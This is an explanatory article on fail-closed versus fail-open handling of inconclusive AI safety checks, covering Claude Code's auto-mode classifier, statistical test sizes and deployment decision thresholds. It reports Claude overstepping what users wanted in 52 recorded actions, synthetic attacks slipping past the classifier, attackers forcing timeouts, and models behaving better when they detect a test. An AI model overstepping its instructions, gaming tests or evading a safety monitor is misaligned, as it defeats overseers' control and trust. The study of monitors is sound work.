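# Counting an Inconclusive Safety Check as a Failure When Deploying AI

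## What an inconclusive safety check is

AI developers run safety checks before they release a model and while it is in use. The result for a model, or for one of its actions, can be safe, unsafe, or inconclusive. Some developers treat an inconclusive result as unsafe and hold back the model or action until someone has shown it to be safe. This rule came to AI from computer security, and its drawback is that it also holds back some harmless models and actions.

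Claude Code applies this rule on a small scale. It is a program from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model, Claude, writes software and runs commands on the user's machine. In a setting called auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews the riskier commands before they run, so that the user does not have to approve each one. Suppose Claude has prepared a command that changes a database, and the classifier does not respond because its server is overloaded. The command may be routine or it may wipe a table. Claude Code does not run it, even though the classifier has found nothing wrong with it. According to Anthropic's list of error messages, Claude Code reports that the classifier is unavailable and that auto mode therefore "cannot determine the safety" of the action. In a blunter message from the same list, Claude Code reports only that auto mode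 was unable to assess the action and is "blocking it for safety".

A safety check is inconclusive when its result supports neither "safe" nor "unsafe" to the standard set. Such a result is called "unknown" when it comes from a program that attempts proofs, "timeout" when the check reaches a time limit, and "abstain" when a checker declines to judge a case. The definition includes the standard because the same evidence can meet a lax standard but not a strict one.

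### Blocking, proceeding, or asking someone else

A system fails closed if it blocks an action when a check gives no verdict, and fails open if it lets the action proceed. Auto mode fails closed, but many sensible systems fail open. On 12 June 2025, a Google Cloud component called Service Control, which checks incoming requests for authorization and quota, read a policy record with blank fields and crashed in every region. Requests failed around the world, and one large region took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover. In its report, which an affected customer reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google promised to rebuild the component to fail open, so that requests still go through when one check breaks. Failing open is easy to defend for a quota check, since the likely harm is that some customers exceed their allowance for an hour, but it would be much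 harder to defend for a check on who may read a file.

A safety check can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is an unsafe system or action that the check lets through, and a false positive is a safe one that it blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the terms this way. Some writers on neural networks reverse them. In the guide *Soundness and Completeness in Neural Network Verification*, for example, a "false positive" is an unsafe network that a tool declares safe.

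An inconclusive result can become a false positive or a false negative, depending on the policy for handling it. Suppose a check gives no verdict on 50 out of 1,000 actions, and 2 of those 50 would do damage. Failing closed stops those 2 but adds 48 false positives, while failing open lets the 48 harmless actions run but adds 2 false negatives. The better policy depends on how bad the damage would be and how disruptive it is to hold up an action, which the check doesn't measure.

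A third option is to pass the case to a slower check or to a person. Auto mode's classifier has a slower check built in. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to err toward blocking, and a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic found that the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It also raised the false-negative rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The rates moved in these directions because the second stage reviews only actions that the first would have blocked, so it can release an action but cannot catch one that the first stage missed.

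Passing the case to a person may be less cautious than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor put 1,053 paid testers through coding sessions and swapped one permission prompt in each for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, and the testers were not working on their own code. The prompts were also not marked as cases that an automatic check had failed to settle, and such a label might have made people look harder. Anthropic's usage data offer some support for this, since users reject 39% of the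 plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Still, sending inconclusive cases to a tired reviewer who approves nearly everything is close to failing open.

When a conversation has grown too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code can show the user an ordinary permission prompt. In an unattended run, there is nobody to prompt, so Claude Code does not take the action.

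### Why a check comes back without a verdict

The causes matter because each one has its own cure.

1. The computation ran out of time. A verifier, meaning a program that tries to prove that a system meets a stated property for every input in a given set, may have to split that set into exponentially many pieces, and it returns "unknown" when it reaches its limit. More computing time may settle the question, as may a sharper method of proof.

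2. The data were too few. Anthropic's 17% rests on 52 actions, which makes about nine misses, and a standard 95% confidence interval around nine in 52 runs from roughly 9% to 30%. A developer who required a miss rate below 20% could not tell from this whether the classifier met the requirement. The cure is more cases, and these come slowly, since Claude must first attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone must then record and label it.

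3. The test did not measure what it should. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on auto mode, and after a round of repairs the classifier missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find weak spots. Ten thousand more attacks of the same sort would make the 7% more precise and leave the rate in ordinary use as uncertain as before. The developer needs a different test.

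4. The case lay outside the checker's competence. As Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, auto mode blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder when the command names the folder only through a variable whose value came from earlier program output. The classifier never receives that output (Anthropic withholds it so that hostile text cannot sway the verdict), so it cannot tell what the command would delete. The block clears once the user or Claude writes out the exact path. Here the cure is to supply what the checker lacks, or to use another checker.

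5. The checker was down. On 27 February 2026 a faulty configuration change took capacity away from the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models, and customers got errors for an hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Google does not describe this as failing closed, though for customers it came to much the same thing. The cure is to repair the checker and run the check again.

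Retrying after a few seconds usually works if the classifier was overloaded. It doesn't help if a separate safety filter refused the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation, since the same text will trigger the filter again. In that case, Anthropic advises the user to start a new conversation or to switch modes and approve the action manually.

### "Unknown" is not a finding of danger

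The verification guide lists "unknown means unsafe" as a common misconception. A typical verifier deliberately overestimates the range of outputs a network can produce. If that whole range is within safe limits, so are the network's actual outputs. If part of it falls outside them, the check is inconclusive, because the network may produce unsafe outputs or the estimate may just be too loose.

Whether a missing verdict should raise anyone's suspicion comes down to a ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action is unsafe after an inconclusive result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

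$$\frac{P(\text{inconclusive} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{inconclusive} \mid \text{safe})}.$$

An overloaded server is equally likely to drop safe and unsafe requests, so if an action had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being harmful before the check timed out, it still does. Other causes can make unsafe actions more likely than safe ones to get an inconclusive result. Dangerous commands may be more complex than ordinary ones and so harder to analyse, and an attacker who knows that timeouts lead to approval has a reason to cause them. An "unknown" result can therefore be evidence of danger, but only if dangerous actions are more likely to produce it, and anyone who treats it as evidence has to show that they are.

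Older versions of Claude Code treated an inconclusive check like a failed one. When the separate filter refused the classifier's request, Claude got the same rejection message as for an action the classifier had judged dangerous, and the refusal counted toward the limit at which auto mode pauses. Newer versions still deny the action, but the denial no longer counts toward the limit, and Claude now gets a message that the action was not judged unsafe. This distinction matters because what to try next depends on why the action was denied.

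A system needs a rule for inconclusive results, even though "unknown" carries so little information, because the command will either run or not run. Without a rule, which one happens usually depends on how somebody happened to write the error handling. The one-in-a-hundred chance also remains. The developer installed the check because that chance was too high to accept unexamined, and an inconclusive result leaves it unexamined.

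Better checkers will reduce the number of undecided cases but never eliminate them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats a guardrail as a program that stands between an AI agent and a computer and decides which programs may run. It proves that no guardrail can block every dangerous program and only dangerous ones, for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs that it considers. The proof is by contradiction. A perfect guardrail could decide whether any given program belongs to the dangerous class, which an earlier step shows no machine can do. A guardrail must therefore allow some dangerous programs, block some safe ones, or leave some programs undecided. The theorem covers all possible programs, so it doesn't estimate how often hard cases occur in practice, and they may be rare for a narrow range of actions.

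### Fail-safe defaults

The engineering argument for blocking appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on protecting information in shared computers. One of its eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, nobody gets access unless the system has identified a reason to grant it.

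They gave two reasons. The first is that the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of the objects in it, and the default decides what happens to those. The second is that a mechanism that grants permission tends to go wrong by refusing access, which people notice quickly because they cannot get their work done, while one that excludes tends to go wrong by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

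The recent cases support the second reason fairly well. When Google's safety filter lost capacity in February 2026, automatic monitoring alerted engineers 17 minutes after the errors began. If the filter had let everything through instead, there would have been no errors to trigger the alert. Anthropic knew of its 52 overstepping actions only because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. *Pandora's Toolbox* adds a mathematical reason to list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. It shows that because the class of dangerous programs is infinite, any finite list of forbidden programs lets some dangerous program through.

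The principle applies less well to AI. A system can check a list to see whether a given user may open a given file, but no list records whether a model is safe, so the default applies in far more cases and has greater drawbacks. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A designer who departs from one should review the design until the trouble is accounted for or proves unimportant. By that standard, Google's quota check can fail open. But they also held that a safeguard gives little protection against attack if people can deliberately bypass it, as an attacker can when a check fails open and can be forced into a timeout.

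The name of the principle can mislead. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail safe* in its glossary as a way of shutting down that prevents damage to specified things but may still allow a security breach. An electric door lock that releases in a power cut is safe for the people inside, but it also lets thieves in. "Fail closed" means only that the system blocks when it fails, which may or may not be safe.

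### What the rule applies to, and how hard it bites

The rule can apply to two different decisions. One is whether to permit a single action. A system makes thousands of these decisions, each within seconds, and a wrong block does little harm if the system can recover from it. Auto mode returns a blocked action to Claude, which usually finds another way, so a false positive leads only to a single retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again. The measured false-positive rate is 0.4%, which Anthropic concedes would still be a serious nuisance if each wrong block ended the session.

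The other decision is whether to release a system. A developer makes this decision a few times a year, using evidence gathered over weeks, and it covers everything users will later do with the model. Wrongly blocking a release withholds the whole product, and the developer can't quickly retry. Evidence that failing closed works tolerably for single commands is therefore only weak evidence that it would work for releases.

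The rule also has a strict form, which blocks the system or action, and a milder form, which lets it proceed but only under stronger safeguards than a clean pass would have required. Claude Code uses the milder form when Claude has handed part of a job to a second agent and a filter blocks the request for a final review of that agent's work. Anthropic has the program deliver the work anyway, with a warning that nobody has reviewed it and that Claude should treat it as untrusted. The company did something similar in 2025, when it released a model under stricter protections before it had settled whether the model needed them.

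## Deciding from test data whether the result is inconclusive

A tester runs a system on a set of cases and counts the failures. To classify the result as "safe", "unsafe" or "inconclusive", the tester needs to set a limit on the failure rate and a confidence level before the first run, for example one failure in 1,000 runs and 95% confidence. The tester also needs a starting assumption, which people often adopt without noticing. When the test is small, this assumption can almost entirely determine the verdict.

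### The starting assumption sets the burden of proof

In statistics, the null hypothesis is the assumption that stands until the data refute it. By the usual convention, the data refute the assumption if they would occur less than 5% of the time if it were true.

Suppose a tester can do only 100 runs, and the null hypothesis is that the system is safe, meaning that it fails at most once in 1,000 runs on average. The tester needs at least two failures to reject this hypothesis, because a system exactly at the limit would fail at least once in about 10% of such tests. A system that fails once in 100 runs on average, ten times the limit, would still pass 74% of the time, and every system would pass if the tester did no runs at all.

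The opposite null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, meaning that it fails at least once per 1,000 runs on average. A perfect record over 100 runs doesn't refute that, since a system with a failure rate of almost 3% would produce the same record one time in twenty. Even a flawless system therefore can't pass a 100-run test, though nearly every system passes it when the null hypothesis is that the system is safe. A developer who reports "no significant evidence of danger" has started from the assumption that the system is safe, and the phrase means little without the number of runs.

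### How drug trials assume the worse case

Drug trials offer an established example of the second assumption. When an effective treatment for a serious disease already exists, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so a company compares its new drug with the old one and tries to show that the new one is not much worse. If the trial started from "no difference", a small and sloppy one would do best, because it would rarely detect a difference. In the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the null hypothesis is therefore that the new drug T falls short of the control drug C by at least a margin M:

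$$H_0: C - T \ge M \qquad\qquad H_a: C - T < M$$

The company sets M in advance. It then computes a 95% confidence interval for C − T, the range of differences consistent with the data, and the drug passes only if the upper end is below M. In one of the guidance's examples, the estimated difference is zero, but the interval extends past M, so the trial has not shown non-inferiority. In another, the new drug is measurably worse than the old one but passes because the whole interval is below M. Europe's regulator, the EMA, likewise requires the entire interval to be on the right side of the margin.

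The FDA wrote this guidance for effectiveness and expressly excluded drug safety, though a draft guideline from the EMA does cover "non-inferiority of risk profiles". The same reasoning applies to AI, as does a weakness that the FDA stresses. Two drugs can look alike in a trial because both worked or because neither did, so the company must use earlier trials to argue that the old drug had its usual effect in this one. A safety test that finds no failures is ambiguous in the same way, since the system may be safe or the test may be unable to provoke or recognise a failure. Running the same test on a system already known to be unsafe would help distinguish these cases.

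### Pass, fail or neither

With a confidence interval for the failure rate, the three outcomes are easy to define:

- The system passes if the upper bound is below the limit.
- It fails if the lower bound is above the limit.
- Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The smallest test that can pass a system is one with no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants a system at the limit *L* to achieve this no more than 5% of the time:

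$$(1-L)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-L)}$$

For *L* = 0.001 this gives 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 clean runs. When *L* is small, ln(1 − *L*) is close to −*L*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*L*. Conversely, *n* runs without a failure put the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three", and it is accurate enough for mental arithmetic. The 3 changes with the confidence level. At 97.5%, the level for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the test needs 3,688 clean runs, and at 50% it needs 693.

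A test of 2,995 runs often gives an inconclusive result for a good system. A system that fails an average of once in 5,000 runs, a fifth of the rate the limit allows, has a 55% chance of completing the test without a failure. If it has any failures, the result is almost always inconclusive. With one failure, the one-sided 95% bounds on the failure rate are about 1 in 58,000 and 1 in 630, and the limit lies between them. One to six failures make the result inconclusive, and seven or more make it a fail.

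The remedy is a longer test that allows for some failures.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 1-in-5,000 system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 87% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 93% |

A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing under every one of these plans, but the plans with more runs hold back fewer good systems. The 5% figure holds only if the tester chooses the plan beforehand. A tester who aims for 2,995 clean runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,740 runs gives a system at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing, and each further extension raises that chance.

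A system that fails once in 500 runs, twice the limit, passes a 2,995-run test about one time in 400, fails it 39% of the time and gets an inconclusive result about 60% of the time. A developer who fails open would therefore release it in most cases. But an inconclusive result is weak evidence that a system fails once in 500 runs rather than once in 5,000. It multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, because the better system gets an inconclusive result 45% of the time.

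### Where testing cannot reach

Halving the limit doubles the number of runs needed, so some limits are too low to test in practice. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical equipment in airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. They pointed out that even this requirement still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

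They asked what a period of perfect operation is worth to somebody who starts with no opinion about the software. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they derived the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. For an even chance of 10⁹ more hours without a failure, the tester must first observe 10⁹ hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy.

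Debugging does not solve this problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 units after 130. The estimate had grown less than fourfold, while the total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults cause failures so rarely that they take a long time to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program has to run without failures for a new period before anyone can be confident in it. An AI developer who retrains a model after a failed test faces much the same difficulties.

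Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought the argument still held. They said that the limit on what testing can support depends on the system and the money available, and rejected the common reading that it is a fixed figure, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests possible, and the doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that marks the answers could be trusted. That doubt is greater for language models, where a second model often does the marking. If the second model misses one failure in ten, a bound of 1 in 1,000 on recorded failures is a bound of about 1 in 900 on real ones, and if it misses whole kinds of failure, the bound doesn't cover them. Industry standards have not resolved the matter. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international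 standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but also says that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### Driverless cars, before and after

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the policy institute RAND, makes the same calculation for driverless cars. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour.

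Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far longer. If they were 20% safer, a test would have a 50% chance of showing it after 5 billion miles and an 80% chance after 11 billion. If they were 5% safer, the fleet would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also considered it a serious error to fail to recognise a better driver, because human drivers would go on causing deaths in the meantime. They mentioned non-inferiority testing as a possible way to shorten the test. By their formula, a society willing to accept a death rate up to 10% above the human one would have an 80% chance of approving the 20%-safer fleet after about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

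Later work corrected some of the statistics. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that estimates of this kind, from RAND and from two companies, relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and it proposed upper confidence limits for between zero and ten fatal crashes. (RAND's figure of 275 million miles doesn't use the bell curve, so the objection leaves it alone.)

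Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out to about three crashes instead of an expected 58. Evidence on injuries of any severity came much sooner. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Kusano and colleagues had already found an 80% lower rate of reported injury crashes after 7.1 million miles.

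This is consistent with the RAND study, which concluded that testing could assess injuries if the cars were much safer than human drivers. Deaths alone remain harder to judge, because the 275 million miles had to be free of deaths and Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also drove nearly all the miles in its data as a working taxi service. If regulators had required statistical proof from the road before any public use, the evidence would have accumulated more slowly, if at all. Kalra and Paddock expected this problem and suggested pilot studies and rules that change as knowledge comes in.

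The results also depend on where the cars drive and what they are compared with. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that put the crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). Different kinds of crash and different human benchmarks probably explain this, but the gap is far wider than the sampling error in 271 million miles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand.

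### What earlier knowledge can add

A developer usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can take that knowledge into account. The assessor chooses a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

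Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit the statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to systems that sometimes fail in testing, as driverless cars do.

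For clean tests the worst prior is easy to find. Suppose the assessor holds with probability θ that the rate is no higher than some ε, which is well below the limit *L*. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining probability just above *L*, where an unsafe system has its best chance of looking safe. After *n* clean runs,

$$P(\text{rate} \le L) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-L)^n}.$$

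With the limit still at 1 in 1,000 and ε set at 1 in 10,000, an assessor who starts 80% sure reaches 95% after 1,731 clean runs, and one who starts 90% sure needs 830. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 3,270, which is more than the ordinary calculation requires, so a prior that weak doesn't reduce the testing needed. One who starts at 95% needs no tests, but the conclusion then depends entirely on the prior, which must itself be justified.

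That burden is heavy. If a developer's only evidence is a record of *k* successes in *k* earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of another success at (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. In the example above, all eight earlier systems would need to have met the 1-in-10,000 standard. The new system would also need to be of the same kind, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that. A new generation of language model with abilities that the last one lacked seems unlikely to count as the same kind.

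The approach looks more promising when release can happen in steps. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a fairly strong prior could reduce the testing driverless cars need to a feasible amount. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) surveys later work, including "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation raises the conservative bound on the chance of completing the next stretch without a failure. The survey also covers methods for reusing evidence from before a software change, if the assessor can argue that the change did no harm.

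### Error bars and rare behaviour in language models

Most safety evaluations of language models are small by these standards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, puts the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Such a test should at least report error bars, but the usual kind are unreliable when the failure rate is near zero. The textbook formula adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the observed rate. With no failures, this gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that even a single clean run proved the system never fails. With one failure in 2,995 runs, the interval runs from below zero to about 0.0009, so the system passes when the result should be inconclusive.

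The author checklist printed with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against error bars that imply negative error rates. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning problems, uses a better formula, the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, and *z* is 1.645, which gives a 90% interval whose upper end serves as a one-sided 95% bound. For one failure in 2,995 runs, the upper end is 0.0015, which is close to the exact bound of 0.0016 and on the correct side of the limit.

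Accurate error bars show when a test is too small, but fixing that takes more data. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single answer per question can miss harmful behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to get round their training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

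Sampling on that scale is expensive, and Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way. They altered the model's internal activity to make a version more willing to answer harmfully, collected answers from this version, and gave each answer a weight:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The term *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the ratio corrects for how much more likely the altered model was than the original to produce that answer. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Under the rule of three, bounding the rate at that level would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it produces an estimate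 rather than a guaranteed bound. If the altered model seldom fails in a way that the original sometimes does, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will show the error.

Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the probability that each query elicits the bad behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably, following a power law, as the number of queries rises. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their tests on misuse. A developer might reasonably rely on a forecast that is a hundred times below the limit, but a forecast only three times below it is still inconclusive, because an error of that size could put the true risk above the limit.

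OpenAI tests this more directly by simulating deployment and measuring how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those users will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this keeps the frequencies realistic but becomes less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer, which is again a problem of sample size.

### When the test cases do not resemble use

Every bound so far is on the failure rate over the cases that the tester drew from. It applies to real use only if real use has the same mix of cases, a condition Littlewood and Strigini attached to their own predictions. They added that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another.

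One can still say how badly the bound suffers. If no kind of case is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the test. The rule of three becomes 3*k*/*n*, and with *k* = 10 the 2,995 clean runs become almost 30,000. If some kind of case never appears in the test, no value of *k* is large enough. Suppose such cases make up a share *q* of real use. The system might fail on all of them, and the bound becomes

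$$(1-q)L + q.$$

If *L* is 1 in 1,000 and only 1% of use falls outside the test, this is about 1.1%, eleven times the limit. Running the same test more times will hardly lower it.

For language models, *k* may be very large. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no hostile intent, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Attackers search for wordings that produce harmful answers, and a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave better in the test.

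Repeating requests can also make a test look larger than it is. The 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests come to more than three million runs, but only 313 different requests. Even if every answer had been harmless and the requests had been drawn at random from what users ask, by the rule of three, almost 1% of users' requests could still be of a kind that can produce a harmful answer.

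## Choosing what an inconclusive result should trigger

A developer with an inconclusive result still has to release the system, hold it back or test it further. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for judging deployed AI systems, notes that evaluation methods usually leave this decision to the organisation adopting the system.

The simplest way to decide is to compare average costs. Let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe given its inconclusive result, *B* the benefit of deploying a safe system, and *L* the loss from deploying an unsafe one. (In the previous section, *p* was a failure rate and *L* the limit on it.) Deploying yields (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average and blocking yields nothing, so blocking is better when

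$$pL > (1-p)B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{L}{B} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Only the ratio of *L* to *B* matters, so a developer can judge how many good releases a single bad one would cancel out without estimating *L* and *B* separately. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same rule to AI models using odds, so that a developer should deploy a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than *B*/*L*.

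### A thousand systems

Suppose a check covers 1,000 systems, of which 20 are unsafe. Unsafe systems pass 5% of the time, get an inconclusive result 45% of the time and fail 50% of the time. For safe systems the figures are 90%, 9% and 1%.

| Result | Unsafe systems | Safe systems | Chance of being unsafe | Blocking pays if *L*/*B* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 | 882 | 0.1% | 882 |
| Inconclusive | 9 | 88.2 | 9.3% | 9.8 |
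| Fail | 10 | 9.8 | 50.5% | 0.98 |

Failing open deploys 10 unsafe systems, and failing closed deploys 1 but holds back about 88 more safe ones. Failing closed therefore holds back about 9.8 safe systems for each extra unsafe one it stops, and this ratio is the threshold. If releasing an unsafe system does less than 9.8 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the developer should fail open.

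If a bad release would cancel out more than 882 good ones, even the systems that pass are too risky to deploy. The familiar policy of releasing systems that pass and blocking those with inconclusive results is therefore right only when *L* is between 9.8 and 882 times *B*.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold equals the odds, before the check, that a system is safe, divided by the ratio from Bayes' rule for how many times as often unsafe systems get an inconclusive result as safe ones. In the example, the odds are 49 to 1 and the ratio is 45/9, or 5. In the last column of the next table, we assume that a block only delays a safe system, which loses a tenth of *B*, and that the later decision about that system is correct.

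| Share of systems that are unsafe | Ratio 1 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 5, block costs *B*/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | 100 | 10 |
| 2% | 49 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

If an inconclusive result has a ratio of 1, the developer should do whatever would have been right without the check. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reports that medical researchers call such a result "indeterminate" and distinguish it from an "uninterpretable" one, such as a blurred scan.

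To estimate the ratio, a developer has to run the check on systems already known to be unsafe and count the inconclusive results. Medical studies often fail to count them. Stahlmann and colleagues report that 40% of studies of one kind of heart scan left inconclusive results out of the analysis. Leaving them out in the example would make the check appear to catch 10 of 11 unsafe systems, or 91%, when it catches only half of them.

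Small samples also make the threshold uncertain. If the 45% came from 9 inconclusive results among 20 known unsafe systems, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 68%, and the threshold would fall from about 19 to 6 across that range. Uncertainty about the base rate of unsafe systems usually matters more. Raising that rate from 0.2% to 10% cuts the threshold by a factor of 55, and a new kind of model has no track record from which to estimate it.

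### Chow's rule

The idea that declining to decide should carry its own penalty goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for when a program should refuse to classify something, which is when the expected penalty for its best guess exceeds the penalty for abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for abstaining, the program answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − *c*, answers "no" when it is below *c*, and abstains in between. If *c* is above one half, the program should never abstain, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

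For deployment, abstaining means holding the system for further checks instead of refusing it for good. Let *C* be the average cost of doing that, including the delay and any mistakes the further checks make. Holding the system is the cheapest choice when *C* is below both *pL* and (1 − *p*)*B*, or

$$\frac{C}{L} < p < 1-\frac{C}{B}.$$

If *L* is 20*B* and *C* is a tenth of *B*, this range runs from 0.5% to 90%. The systems that passed fall outside it, but the inconclusive ones, at 9.3%, fall within it. So do the ones that failed, because unsafe systems are so rare in this population that about half the failures are false alarms.

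Doctors face the same choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Further tests are worth their risks only when the probability falls between the two thresholds.

### Paying for more evidence

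Further evidence is worth at most the expected loss from the mistake it would prevent. For a system with an inconclusive result, that is the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*B*, which is 0.91*B* when *L* = 20*B*. Perfect evidence would let the developer release all 88 safe systems and none of the 9 unsafe ones.

A real check makes mistakes, so it is worth less than a perfect one. Suppose a second check lets through 20% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Applied to the inconclusive group, it releases 1.8 unsafe systems and 79.4 safe ones. At *L* = 20*B*, this gains about 43*B* over blocking the whole group, or 0.45*B* per system, before subtracting the cost of the check. If *L* is above 44*B*, the check is worthless because a system that passes it is still too risky to release. If *L* is below about 1.2*B*, the check is also worthless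 because the developer would release even the systems that fail it. Between these values, a second check that tended to make the same mistakes as the first would be worth less.

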